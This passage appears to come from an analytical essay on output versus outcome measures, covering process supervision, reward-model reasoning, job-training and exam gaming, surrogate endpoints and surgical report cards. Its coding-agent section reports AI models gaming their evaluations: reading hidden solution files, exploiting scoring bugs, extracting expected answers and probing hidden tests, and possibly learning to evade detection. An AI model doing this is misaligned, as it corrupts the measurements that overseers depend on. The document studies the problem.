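Process supervision appears to have a natural advantage because it provides more information per solution. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that, under certain conditions, this advantage is limited. In their model, the total reward for a sequence of H steps is the sum of a reward for each step. Process supervision reveals every step's reward and outcome supervision reveals only the total. They use the totals to fit a function that assigns a reward to each step. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error in the estimated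 value of any policy is then at most a constant times:

H^(3/2) × √(C × log(|R|/δ) / n)

Here n is the number of sequences in the data, and |R| is the number of reward functions considered. C measures coverage, meaning how much more often the policy takes any given step in any given situation than the policy that produced the data. If the number of steps doubles and everything else stays the same, keeping this bound equally tight takes eight times as much data. The amount of data needed grows polynomially with the number of steps, whereas earlier reasoning had suggested it could grow exponentially.

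The total scores of routes through a maze can reveal the value of single steps. Suppose a walker goes left or right to the same junction, and then up or down. If left-up earns 5 points and left-down earns 3, going up is worth 2 points more than going down. That difference does not depend on how the walker reached the junction, so if right-up earns 4, right-down must earn 2, even though nobody has tried it.

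The theorem assumes that situations have this property, that the true reward function is among those under consideration, and that all the data are collected before learning starts. Much reinforcement learning for language models gathers new data during training, a case Jia and colleagues leave for future work.

Different solutions from a language model also rarely pass through the same situation. If the situation is all the text so far, two solutions never share one after their text differs. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that, when each token (a word or part of a word) counts as a step, coverage of single steps amounts to coverage of whole sequences. A policy that is twice as likely as the old one to choose each of ten tokens in a row is 1,024 times as likely to produce the sequence. The bound still holds, but it may be too loose to guarantee much for either outcome or process supervision.

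Jia and colleagues' other main result concerns step labels that come from final answers. Take two three-step solutions that both begin with a 0.5 chance of success. The first reaches a wrong answer, and its chances after each step are 0.9, 0.9 and 0. The second reaches the right answer, with chances of 0.2, 0.2 and 1. Rewarding each step for the chance itself gives the wrong solution a total of 1.8 and the right one 1.4. Rewarding each step for the *change* in the chance gives them totals of −0.5 and +0.5. Jia and colleagues prove that rewarding these changes preserves the best policy, while rewarding the chances themselves can favour a worse one.

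These results are about how much data a learner needs when the rewards are accurate. They don't show whether a policy will find ways to fool an inaccurate judge.

### Reward models that are right for the wrong reasons

Some reward models write out reasons before they give a verdict, so developers can supervise these models' own reasoning. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, studied reward models that compare two answers and pick the better one. They broke human experts' explanations into separate points and measured how many of those points also appeared in each model's reasoning.

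In one example, the user wanted advertisements of at most 100 characters for a product called Tips. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose the answer that the human expert preferred. The larger model, o3, noticed that the rejected answer was too long and never named the product, and it made three of the expert's four points. o3-mini praised the preferred answer's emoji and labels and made none of the expert's points. Across the whole test, the two models picked the preferred answer about equally often, but o3-mini's reasons matched the experts' almost 50 per cent less. Even the best of the 19 models tested matched only about 40 per cent of the human points.

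Wang and colleagues then trained their own judges. Rewarding only correct verdicts lowered the match with human reasons from 25 to 21 per cent. The share of the judges' reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 18 to 62 per cent. Multiplying the reward for the verdict by a reward for the reasons raised the match to 37 per cent, and the judges also did better on tests of their verdicts. The larger of two models averaged 84.6 per cent on two benchmarks, compared with 80.3 per cent after verdict-only training.

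Judges rewarded only for their reasons gave verdicts that contradicted those reasons. The two halves of the reward worked better together than either did alone. The paper calls correct verdicts with bad reasons "deceptive alignment", but relying on superficial cues requires no intention to deceive.

Checking a model's reasoning adds more information when the answer is easy to guess. A judge that guesses between two answers is right half the time. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, found that even leading models gave flawed critiques with 20 to 30 per cent of their correct verdicts. In mathematics, the models they tested rarely reached a correct answer through invalid reasoning, because a problem has so many possible answers. By Holmström's informativeness principle, a check on reasoning is therefore worth more for a two-way choice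 than for a problem whose answer could be any number.

### Are step rewards easier or harder to hack?

Stuhlmüller and Byun's argument suggests that step rewards should be harder to game, while DeepSeek's experience and the AIME experiment suggest they are easier to game. These claims conflict less than they seem to because they are about different instruments.

| | Fixed rule | Learned judge |
|---|---|---|
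| Steps | Proof checker | Process reward model |
| Final answer | Answer key | Outcome reward model |

Most comparisons set a process reward model, which is learned, against a fixed answer key. A policy can use fluent wording to get a higher score from a learned model, but no wording will make an answer of 17 match a key of 16. Learned models that score whole answers have the same weakness. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found that true quality eventually fell as policies trained against them. Policies can also exploit fixed rules. For example, coding agents can exploit the tests that check their programs.

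Few comparisons keep the type of instrument the same, and their results are mixed. Uesato and colleagues trained policies against both kinds of learned reward model and got almost identical results. But the training was light, and their process reward model began as a copy of their outcome reward model, which may have made the two alike. In a smaller experiment, Lightman and colleagues used one large reward model to label both the steps and the whole solutions for training smaller reward models. The step labels still produced better rankings. This suggests that process supervision is better for training a reward model, but it doesn't show whether the resulting model would be harder for a policy to game.

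The link does affect which failures a perfect instrument would miss. A perfect step checker would still accept a solution that avoids mistakes by making no progress, and a perfect answer key would still accept £20 minus £4 for the six pens because the final answer is correct. A developer with an answer key can catch both failures by requiring a correct answer as well as sound steps, as *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* did with verdicts and reasons. No key is available during training for a long-range forecast or a policy recommendation, so the developer has to rely on people or learned judges to assess the answer as well as the steps. Rewarding answers then loses the main advantage it has in mathematics.

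## Rewarding outputs: test scores, placements and passing code

An answer key is useful because a final answer is complete and easy to separate from the reasoning behind it. The same is true of many outputs outside mathematics. An official can count the trainees who leave with a job, an examiner can mark a paper, and a computer can test a patch in seconds. The result comes soon after the work, and it is usually clear which centre, school or agent produced it.

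Outcomes are much harder to measure. The Job Training Partnership Act of 1982 set up an American programme to help poor people earn more. To measure its success, officials needed to know what trainees would have earned without training. Courty and Marschke (2003) report in *Making Government Accountable* that an experiment to find this out covered only 16 of more than 620 training centres, yet took seven years and, by one estimate, cost over $21 million. The Department of Labor therefore relied on simpler measures, such as how many trainees had a job when they left.

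Rewarding outputs also leaves people free to choose their methods. Supporters of performance measurement see this as a strength because local staff know local conditions better than distant officials do. Courty and Marschke point out that the same knowledge helps staff find ways to raise the numbers, and officials discover these only later. Counting outputs also doesn't test whether they lead to the outcome. For example, a trainee who loses a job within days of starting it can still count as a success.

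### Choosing when a trainee leaves

In the programme's early years, the most important measure was the share of trainees who had a job on the day their centre closed their file. Centres that beat their annual target received a larger budget. The job was the output, and the outcome was higher earnings over the rest of the trainee's working life.

Centres had some choice over when to close a trainee's file, because training had no fixed end and caseworkers could add courses as they learned what the trainee needed. Under the previous programme, some centres had kept files open for two or three years after last seeing the trainee. The Department therefore required centres to close the file of anyone who had received no training for 90 days.

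Courty and Marschke found that centres used those 90 days in the way that produced the highest score. If a trainee had a job when training ended, centres on average closed the file that day. They closed the other files as soon as the trainee found work, or at the end of the 90 days if the trainee found none. Requiring centres to report on the last day of training would have lowered their employment rates by 20 per cent on average.

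Centres' behaviour at the end of the year suggests that they waited to close files to protect their chance of an award, not simply because they were still helping people look for work. Suppose the target is 64 per cent, and a centre has closed 100 files, 66 of them for people with jobs. Ten more trainees have finished training but are out of work. Closing their files now would lower the centre's rate to 60 per cent and lose it the award, so it waits until next year. A centre with 80 successes can close all ten files and still report 73 per cent. One with only 50 successes has already missed the target, so it might as well close them too. Centres far above or far below the target did tend to close these files sooner, which is hard to explain by their trainees' needs.

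The training centres that did most to time trainees' exit dates to improve their figures also had the smallest earnings gains per trainee. Courty and Marschke conclude in *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives* that the practice harmed the programme's real goal, and they think that tracking cases to find the best exit date took resources away from training. This is plausible, but bad management might also explain both the poor training and the gaming.

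In 1990, the Department switched to measures of employment and earnings over the three months after exit. Courty and Marschke later surveyed managers at some of the centres. Nine of the eleven who answered questions about the change said caseworkers had started monitoring trainees until the three months were over. Some centres offered childcare, transport or clothing allowances, and caseworkers pressed employers to keep trainees on until the third month. The managers said they did not contact the trainees after that. Some of this help may have had lasting value, but the centres had a reason to provide it only until the new measurement date.

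The Department also dropped a measure of cost per placement in 1990, because it discouraged longer training. Courty and Marschke see these changes as trial and error, in which officials set a measure, local managers learn to game it, and officials revise it.

### Job placements and later earnings

Even an accurate count of placements can be a poor measure of training, because it includes people who would have found jobs anyway. *Do Short-Run Performance Measures Predict Long-Run Impacts?* (Heckman, Heinrich and Smith, 2011) tested how well such counts predicted what the training achieved. It used the experiment at the 16 centres, which randomly gave some accepted applicants access to the programme and excluded others for 18 months.

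Comparing the two groups shows the average gain from training, but not the gain for any one person. Heckman and colleagues therefore sorted people into 43 overlapping subgroups by characteristics such as age, education and how recently they had worked. They estimated the gain for each subgroup and checked whether subgroups with better short-term results had gained more.

Heckman and colleagues found a very weak relationship between four short-term measures, including wages at exit and employment three months later, and gains in earnings and employment over 18 and 30 months. Across 32 comparisons, counting men and women separately, no measure explained more than 12.5 per cent of the variation in gains between groups, and most explained less than 3 per cent. For women, 15 of the 16 relationships were negative. Groups of women whose average wage at exit was a dollar an hour higher gained about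 $578 less in earnings over 18 months.

Heckman and colleagues conclude that the measures may have pushed centres away from the programme's goal, but the evidence that the measures were uninformative is stronger than the evidence that they were harmful. Only one of the 32 relationships was statistically significant at the 5 per cent level, about as many as chance would produce. The estimated gains for each group were also imprecise, which limits how much of their variation any measure could explain.

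Measures taken three months after people left training usually predicted the gains less well than measures taken at exit. The later measures still counted everyone with a job, whether or not the training had helped them get it.

Heckman and colleagues review six other studies, of which four reached similar conclusions and two had mixed results. The most favourable study covered a programme that trained welfare recipients as home health aides. The trainees were similar to one another and all received the same training, so their short-term results may have been easier to compare.

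The analysis shows whether the measures directed centres to the people who would benefit most, but not whether having targets made staff work harder, which could have helped every trainee. Harder work on placements may not produce lasting jobs, however. When employment programmes' contracts moved from partly to fully performance-based pay, job placements appeared to rise among people who were easier to employ, but the jobs did not last longer (Koning and Heinrich, 2013).

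### Prizes for exam results in Kenya

*Teacher Incentives* (Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer, 2010) reports a randomised trial in western Kenya. In 1998 and 1999, a Dutch charity, International Child Support, offered prizes to teachers at 50 primary schools chosen at random from 100. The prizes ranged from bed linen to a suit and were worth 21 to 43 per cent of a typical teacher's monthly salary. Teachers won them if their school had the highest or most improved average scores on district exams in grades 4 to 8.

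The charity tried to prevent gaming. It counted only pupils who were enrolled when the scheme started, so schools could not improve their average by recruiting stronger pupils. It also gave low scores to pupils who missed exams, so that schools would not benefit if weak pupils dropped out.

Scores on the prize formula rose substantially, but about two-thirds of the increase came from more pupils taking the exams. A pupil who missed a multiple-choice exam counted as scoring 15, while one who guessed every answer would probably score about 25. If 20 of a school's 100 pupils guessed every answer instead of missing the exam, the school's average would rise by two points without anyone learning more. The dropout rate, which the charity had hoped to reduce, did not change.

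Pupils also scored higher on the district exams, but their gains on separate exams that did not count towards the prizes were small and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Pupils improved more on multiple-choice questions than on fill-in-the-blank questions, which suggests that they had learned exam technique.

Teachers' behaviour fits this explanation. They did not come to school more often, but headmasters reported more exam preparation sessions. Three-quarters of the teachers interviewed said they had set more homework, but pupils reported no difference from the comparison schools.

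The gains on the formula did not last after the prizes ended. The estimated effect on test scores was still positive, but it was smaller and no longer statistically significant, so the trial does not rule out some lasting learning. Pupils may also have benefited from better exam technique, since a national exam determines which secondary school, if any, they can attend, although one pupil's gain can come at another's expense when places are limited.

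J-PAL calculates that in the second year the scheme improved test scores by 6.29 standard deviations per $100 spent, but had no effect on long-run scores. A funder who looked only at the rewarded exams could therefore have greatly overestimated its benefits.

### Medical readings that stand in for survival

Medical researchers often use *surrogate endpoints*, such as blood pressure or cholesterol, because measuring a treatment's effect on deaths can take years. These readings are outputs of treatment, and the outcome is whether patients live longer or better.

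The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which began in the 1980s, showed how badly a surrogate can fail. People who have frequent irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die, so doctors prescribed drugs to suppress the irregular beats. CAST tested whether this saved lives. The researchers first tried the drugs on each patient and kept only patients whose irregular beats the drugs suppressed, then randomly assigned them to a drug or a placebo.

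Of 755 patients given the drug encainide or flecainide, 63 (8.3 per cent) died during an average follow-up of ten months, compared with 26 of 743 (3.5 per cent) given a placebo. The drugs more than doubled the risk of death even though they worked as intended on the heartbeat. The usual explanation is that they could also trigger more dangerous heart rhythms.

In 1989, the biostatistician Ross Prentice proposed a way to judge whether a surrogate can replace an outcome in a trial. A test for whether the treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test for whether it affects the outcome. *Prentice's criterion* requires the surrogate to capture the whole effect of the treatment:

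P(outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(outcome | surrogate)

In other words, once researchers know a patient's reading, knowing which treatment the patient received should not help them predict survival. In CAST, it clearly would have helped. If irregular heartbeats had reflected everything the drugs did, patients with fewer irregular heartbeats should have survived more often.

Statisticians call this kind of failure the *surrogate paradox*. A treatment improves a reading that is associated with better outcomes, yet makes the outcome worse. A harmful side effect can cause it, as in CAST. It can also happen when the reading and the outcome share a cause. For example, damaged heart muscle might cause both irregular beats and death. Suppressing the beats would then not repair the damage, and even a small side effect would make the treatment harmful overall.

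The paradox can occur without any side effect if a treatment affects patients differently. Suppose that a higher reading improves the chance of survival for only 20 of 100 patients. A drug lowers the reading by 10 points in those 20 and raises it by 10 in the other 80. The average reading rises by 6 points, but the drug reduces the 20 patients' chance of survival without improving anyone else's.

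Prentice's criterion applies to a particular treatment, so a surrogate that works for one drug may fail for another. The same holds for exam scores. If better textbooks raise scores by teaching pupils more, a given score may reflect the same amount of learning with or without the textbooks. But if prizes lead teachers to drill exam technique, that score reflects less learning in a school with prizes than in one without.

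Checking the criterion also requires the outcome data that the surrogate was supposed to replace. Researchers can still save time if one long trial justifies using the surrogate in later trials of similar treatments, but they have to judge how similar the treatments are.

### Code that passes its tests

Developers often reward coding agents for passing *unit tests*, automated tests that each check a small part of a program. Unlike the learned judges of reasoning steps, a fixed test does not give a higher score for confident wording. It also checks code much faster than a person can, so developers can use it on huge numbers of attempts. Users' immediate ratings are also a quick check on outputs, but they depend on people's impressions.

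Tests check only a few cases. Suppose a programmer asks for a function that identifies leap years and tests it on 2000, 2023 and 2024. A function that accepts every even year passes all three tests but wrongly accepts 2022. An agent can write such a function by mistake, but reinforcement learning that rewards passing these tests rewards it as much as a correct one.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) argues that people often trust such rewards too much because the checks are objective. The checks are also narrow, so very different behaviour can receive the same score. Code that hard-codes the expected answers passes the tests as easily as code that works. An agent with access to the test files may also be able to look up those answers or tamper with the tests.

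METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses methods that the task forbids. In 2025, it reported that OpenAI's o3 model exploited the scoring in about 30 per cent of attempts at one set of research-engineering tasks, compared with 0.7 per cent at a broader set of software tasks. One likely reason for the difference is that the model could see the scoring code in the first set.

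Detecting these exploits usually requires someone to inspect what the agent did. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) made detection automatic by planting loopholes in text games and recording when models used them. In some games, the model could open a hidden file containing the solution. In others, it could exploit a bug in the game's code or interfere with its opponent's instructions.

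The twelve models had an average hack rate of 17.2 per cent, with individual models ranging from 8.5 to 28.5 per cent. The rate was 12.7 per cent for hidden solutions and 34.8 per cent for bugs. In further experiments with five of the leading models, most hacked more often as the games became harder. Harder games make honest play less likely to succeed without making the loophole harder to use. Explicitly forbidding hacks reduced hacking but did not eliminate it.

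These games had planted loopholes, so the rates do not show how often coding agents cheat in everyday work. The rate also depends heavily on the setting. For example, o3 hacked in 16 per cent of runs in these games, between its two rates on METR's tasks. Comparing hack rates from different years is therefore misleading unless the tasks, instructions and access to the scoring code stay the same.

### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

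Cheating can also make it hard to tell what a model can do. METR estimates a model's *50% time horizon*, the length of task that it has an even chance of completing. A two-hour horizon means that the model succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected more cheating than for any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it used intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

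| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 70 per cent if it counts as success, and 50 per cent (three of six) if the evaluator leaves out the cheating attempts. These tasks could therefore be above, below or exactly at the model's time horizon, depending on the scoring rule.

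None of the rules measures what the model could have done honestly. Counting cheating as failure underestimates a model that could have solved the task but took a shortcut. Counting it as success treats finding a flaw in the test as the skill the test was meant to measure. Leaving it out discards many of the hardest tasks, and METR had no data left for several of the most informative long tasks. Even before any were left out, only five of the test suite's 228 tasks were designed to take 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder.

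METR's standard rule is to count cheating as failure, but it does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Based on other benchmark results and the general trend, it judged that the model's abilities were not far beyond the best existing models. (OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.)

Closing the loopholes would make the next measurement easier to interpret, but METR warns that a fall in observed undesirable behaviour would not necessarily be reassuring, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. A count of detected cheating is itself an output measure, so training a model to lower it may either reduce cheating or make it harder to spot.

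### From writing code to getting people to use it

An output can be a poor guide to the outcome even when nobody is gaming it. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied how AI tools affected different stages of software production. They used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with someone who had a similar record of activity in the same week a year earlier, when AI tools were less common.

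The table shows estimated activity after developers adopted all three kinds of tool in the study: tools that suggest code as developers type, agents that work alongside them and agents that work on their own. A value of 1 means no change.

| Measure | Activity relative to no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
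| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180 per cent, but releases rose by only 30 per cent. A company that judged its programmers by commits would think they had become almost three times as productive. If it counted lines of code, it would think they had become 17 times as productive.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to work that people still have to do at each stage, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. In their model, each stage combines the material from the stage before with human effort. They estimate an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for human work. If code and human work have equal weight, a standard formula with this elasticity is:

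output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human work⁻³)^(−1/3)

Suppose both quantities start at 1, so output is also 1. Doubling the amount of code raises output to 1.21. Even unlimited code would raise output to only 1.26, because people would have no more time to review the code. The equal weights are only for illustration, but this limit is why a very large increase early in the chain can lead to only a modest one later.

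More releases did not lead to more use either. Demirer and colleagues looked at the Apple App Store, the Google Play Store, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge, a site for downloading software. The number of new apps clearly rose on three of the four after mid-2025. But total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by downloads or ratings, did not rise on any of them. A growing share of new apps did not reach even a modest audience.

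The extra apps may be worse, or people may need more time to find them. The data are not enough to tell which explanation is right, and they do not measure quality directly. They also leave out most software that companies build for their own staff, who may start using a new release without having to find it in an app store.

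## Rewarding final outcomes: delay, noise, selection and means

Outcome measures appeal to funders because they give little reward for work that does not improve the outcome. A company that paid its programmers by how many people use their software would have paid little for the extra code in Demirer and colleagues' study. Similarly, a clinic paid by outcomes earns nothing for rushing through every step of the guideline if its mothers still haemorrhage. The funder does not need to know which steps work. In principle, fidelity is also as high as it can be, because a complete and accurate record of the outcome is a record of the goal itself.

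Records of outcomes are seldom complete. Public reports of heart surgery results most often use operative mortality, according to Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues (2026) in *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery*. This typically means death during the hospital stay or within 30 days of the operation. A patient who goes home and dies on day 31 counts as a survivor. So does one who lives but has a severe stroke, which is why many reporting systems also count major complications.

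### Rare events and slow results

Suppose a surgeon performs 100 heart operations a year, and each patient independently has a 2 per cent chance of dying. She can expect two deaths a year. The chance of exactly k deaths is:

P(k) = C(100, k) × 0.02^k × 0.98^(100 − k)

Here C(100, k) is the number of ways to pick k patients out of 100. The chance of no deaths is 0.98^100, or 13.3 per cent. The chance of three or fewer deaths is 85.9 per cent, so the chance of four or more is 14.1 per cent. Among 100 equally good surgeons, about 13 would therefore have a year with no deaths, and about 14 would have a death rate at least twice their true one.

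The table compares this surgeon with one whose patients are twice as likely to die.

| Deaths in a year | True rate 2% | True rate 4% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.3% | 1.7% |
| One or two | 54.4% | 21.5% |
| Three | 18.2% | 19.7% |
| Four or more | 14.1% | 57.1% |

In about one year in seven, the worse surgeon records fewer deaths than the better one. If one surgeon in ten has the 4 per cent rate and the rest have the 2 per cent rate, a surgeon with four or more deaths in a year has only a 31 per cent chance of being one of the worse ones. A hospital that dismissed everyone with four or more deaths would lose about two good surgeons for each bad one.

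Waiting for more data helps, but slowly. Each surgeon would have to perform about 1,140 operations to tell the two rates apart by the usual statistical standard (an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference and a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm). That would take more than 11 years, and by then their skills and methods may have changed. If better medicine halved both death rates, each surgeon would need about 2,300 operations. Leivaditis and colleagues note that falling mortality has already made it harder to distinguish good providers from bad ones.

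Publishing results by hospital rather than by surgeon bases each figure on more operations, so luck affects it less, but it hides differences between surgeons. In Baker's model, this luck is the noise term, which lowers the best rate of pay. Unlike a surgeon, the developer of an AI agent can sometimes reduce the noise by running the agent on the same task many times.

### Report cards for heart surgery

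In December 1990, New York started publishing hospitals' death rates after coronary bypass surgery, which routes blood around blocked arteries in the heart. It added rates for individual surgeons in 1992, and Pennsylvania published both in November of that year. Most bypass operations are not emergencies, so surgeons have some choice over which patients they accept.

Suppose a surgeon sees 100 patients. Of these, 80 are fairly healthy, each with a 1 per cent chance of dying after surgery. The other 20 are very ill, each with a 10 per cent chance of dying with surgery and a 20 per cent chance without it. If she operates on everyone, she can expect 2.8 deaths. If she turns away the 20 sickest, her published death rate falls from 2.8 to 1.0 per cent, but the expected number of deaths among all 100 patients rises to 4.8.

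Both states adjusted their figures for how ill patients were, which should remove the reward for turning sick patients away. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) gives three reasons why it may not. Doctors can choose patients by details that the database leaves out, such as how severe someone's diabetes is. Weaker surgeons probably do worst with very sick patients, so a healthier caseload hides their weakness. And even if the adjustment is right on average, results for sick patients may be less predictable, and a few unlucky deaths can damage a surgeon's reputation more than a few unexpected survivals improve it.

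To test for selection, Dranove and colleagues studied a group whom surgeons could not choose, elderly Medicare patients admitted to hospital with a heart attack. Almost everyone who survives a heart attack goes to hospital. They compared changes in New York and Pennsylvania between 1987 and 1994 with changes in other states, and judged how ill patients were by their hospital use in the previous year.

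After the report cards appeared, bypass patients in the two states became healthier relative to those elsewhere, with previous hospital spending about 4 to 5 per cent lower, but heart-attack patients did not. Bypass surgery after a heart attack became more common, by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points on a base of 13.1 per cent, but the whole increase was among patients who had not been in hospital the year before. Sicker patients also had fewer angioplasties, which widen the artery with a balloon.

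The healthier patients gained little from the extra surgery. Readmissions for heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points more among the sicker patients than among the healthier ones, on a base of 9.4 per cent. The sicker patients' death rate rose by 0.82 points in one version of the analysis and did not clearly change in another. One benefit of the report cards was that more of the severely ill heart-attack patients went to teaching hospitals, which may have been better able to treat them. Dranove and colleagues still conclude that the report cards harmed patients overall, at least in the short run.

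Defenders of the report cards point to New York's falling death rates. Leivaditis and colleagues cite a study showing that the state's risk-adjusted death rate after bypass surgery fell from 4.17 to 2.45 per cent between 1989 and 1992. *The effects of New York's bypass surgery provider profiling* (Peterson, DeLong and colleagues, 1998) reports that the unadjusted 30-day death rate among elderly patients fell by 33 per cent between 1987 and 1992, compared with 19 per cent nationwide. The study also found no sign that patients had lost access to surgery. The share of elderly New York bypass patients who had the operation in another state fell slightly, and heart-attack patients in New York became more likely to have bypass surgery.

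When Dranove and colleagues looked only at people who had bypass surgery, as the earlier studies had done, they also found that the report cards seemed to cut the death rate within a year by about one percentage point. When they looked at everyone with a heart attack, the improvement disappeared, so they attribute the apparent improvement to a healthier mix of surgical patients. Peterson and colleagues' evidence on access does not rule this out, because access can improve on average while the sickest patients lose it. Their finding that bypass patients' risk before surgery was rising is harder to reconcile with selection, but their data end in 1992, the year New York began to name surgeons.

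Surgeons themselves reported being more selective. In a survey described by Leivaditis and colleagues, 66 per cent of New York heart surgeons said they would be less likely to operate on a high-risk bypass patient than on an equally risky patient with a torn aorta, whose result the state did not publish. Surgeons may not do what they say in a survey. The two patients also need different operations for different conditions, so publication may not fully explain the answers.

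The reports may also have improved care by driving out weak surgeons. According to MDedge, a medical news site, Ashish Jha and Arnold Epstein found that good or bad ratings did not shift patients between New York hospitals, but that surgeons with low ratings were more likely to retire or stop practising. If those surgeons were less skilled, their departure helped patients. But each surgeon had so few deaths that some of those with low ratings were probably unlucky rather than less skilled.

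Dranove and colleagues suggest reporting results for everyone with an illness instead of only those who have an operation. A hospital could not then improve its figures by refusing surgery to a heart-attack patient, because the patient would count either way. Some states have instead excluded the riskiest cases from their published figures, such as heart-attack patients in cardiogenic shock, whose hearts cannot pump enough blood. Leivaditis and colleagues report that surgeons and hospitals avoided risk less after this change. However, the figures no longer measure how well hospitals treat the excluded patients.

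### Creaming and parking in the Work Programme

Funders can stop providers from choosing their clients and still have a selection problem. The United Kingdom's Work Programme, which started in 2011, paid mostly private companies to find jobs for long-term unemployed people. Each of its 18 areas had two or three main providers, and the public employment service assigned claimants to them at random. But the providers could decide how much help to give each person, so they could concentrate on the people most likely to find work (*creaming*) and neglect those least likely to (*parking*).

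Carter and Whitworth (2015), in *Creaming and Parking in Quasi-Marketised Welfare-to-Work Schemes*, describe a scheme that paid providers a small fee for taking someone on, until the government ended that fee in April 2014. The main payment came after the person had worked for three or six months, and further payments followed every four weeks for up to two years. This delay left providers short of money for expensive help at the start, when people with serious difficulties needed it most.

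To discourage creaming and parking, the government set different payments for nine groups of claimants. It defined the groups mainly by the type of benefit each person received, which was simple to administer but a poor guide to that person's chance of finding work. Carter and Whitworth tested this by following 528 people in a national household survey who resembled claimants in four of the groups. About 18 per cent moved into lasting work over roughly a year, and knowing people's payment groups was almost no help in predicting which of them would.

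A statistical model that used personal characteristics did better. About 37 per cent of the people in the tenth with the best predicted chances found lasting work, compared with under 2 per cent in the tenth with the worst. Each tenth contained only about 50 people, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the gap is large.

If the fee is the same for both groups, a provider has good reason to prefer the first. Suppose cheap coaching raises that group's chance of work by a tenth, from 37 to about 41 per cent. The provider then earns nearly four extra payments per 100 people. Much more expensive help might double the other group's chance, from 2 to 4 per cent, but earn only two extra payments per 100 people.

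Several studies suggest that providers acted on this incentive. One provider told researchers that it sorted clients into colour-coded groups. Staff saw "green" clients once or twice a week, while a "red" client might get one phone call a month. The provider said that nobody called this parking, but "it's happening". A government-commissioned evaluation also concluded that creaming and parking were going on. Civil Society's *Creaming and parking are inevitable side effects of Work Programme, research suggests* reports that many providers considered both a "rational response to payment-by-results". Rees, Whitworth and Carter's *Support for all in the UK Work Programme* attributes creaming and parking to tight budgets and very ambitious targets as well as the crude payment groups.

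This evidence comes mainly from interviews, so it doesn't show how many people providers neglected or how many of those people would have found work with more help. Carter and Whitworth also note that public services can fail the same people and that no provider can do much about poor health or a lack of local jobs.

One proposal is to use a statistical model to sort claimants into perhaps three bands, and to pay providers most for those least likely to find work. Australia introduced a scheme of this kind in 2009, with a detailed classification and four bands. Some claimants were put in the wrong band, and providers gamed the scheme, since they gain if a client looks harder to place than he is.

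### Risk adjustment and hospital readmissions

Like the American placement counts, the Work Programme's payments covered people who would have found jobs anyway. To leave them out, a funder has to estimate what would have happened without the provider.

A comparison group supplies that estimate from similar people whom the provider did not serve. The Work Programme's random assignment made it possible to compare providers in the same area fairly, since each received a similar mix of people. It could not show what any of them achieved compared with no programme at all. Risk adjustment supplies the estimate from a statistical model, which uses each person's recorded characteristics to predict the result under average care. A common version for hospitals is:

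adjusted rate = (actual cases ÷ predicted cases) × average rate

Suppose 200 of a hospital's 1,000 patients return within a month of going home. If the model predicts 200 returns and the average rate is 20 per cent, the hospital's adjusted rate is also 20 per cent. If staff then record more of the illnesses these patients already had, and the prediction rises to 220, the adjusted rate drops to 18.2 per cent, although nobody's care or health has changed.

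Something like this seems to have happened in the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program, through which Medicare penalises American hospitals if too many patients with certain conditions are readmitted. Early studies credited the programme with a large fall in readmissions. But soon after Congress created it, Medicare began to let hospitals list up to 24 additional illnesses on each claim instead of eight. *The Medical Hospital Readmission Reduction Program* (2019), a commentary in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, explains that this made patients appear to be getting sicker, so adjusted readmission rates appeared to fall.

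According to the trade publication RevCycleIntelligence, *Decreases In Readmissions Credited To Medicare's Program To Reduce Hospital Readmissions Have Been Overstated* (Ody, Grabowski, Cutler and colleagues, 2019) estimated that allowing for the new claim format made the fall in readmissions for the targeted conditions 48 per cent smaller, leaving a fall of roughly 1.35 percentage points.

Ody and colleagues also criticised the comparison groups in earlier studies because they started with lower readmission rates. If readmissions everywhere fall by a tenth, a group that starts at 20 per cent improves by two points and one that starts at 10 per cent improves by only one. A researcher who compares the two will credit the programme with the extra point even if the programme did nothing. Mathias (2019) reports in *Reduced readmissions credited to HRRP overstated* that once the team had also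 adjusted for the different starting rates, the declines were no longer statistically distinguishable from those in the comparison groups.

MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, found that adjusted readmission rates continued to fall after 2014, which a 2011 change to the claim form cannot easily explain. But MedPAC also says hospitals may have gradually recorded illnesses more fully because new payment incentives rewarded it. In another passage, quoted on 3M's blog, MedPAC concluded that the programme had contributed to a significant decline in readmissions.

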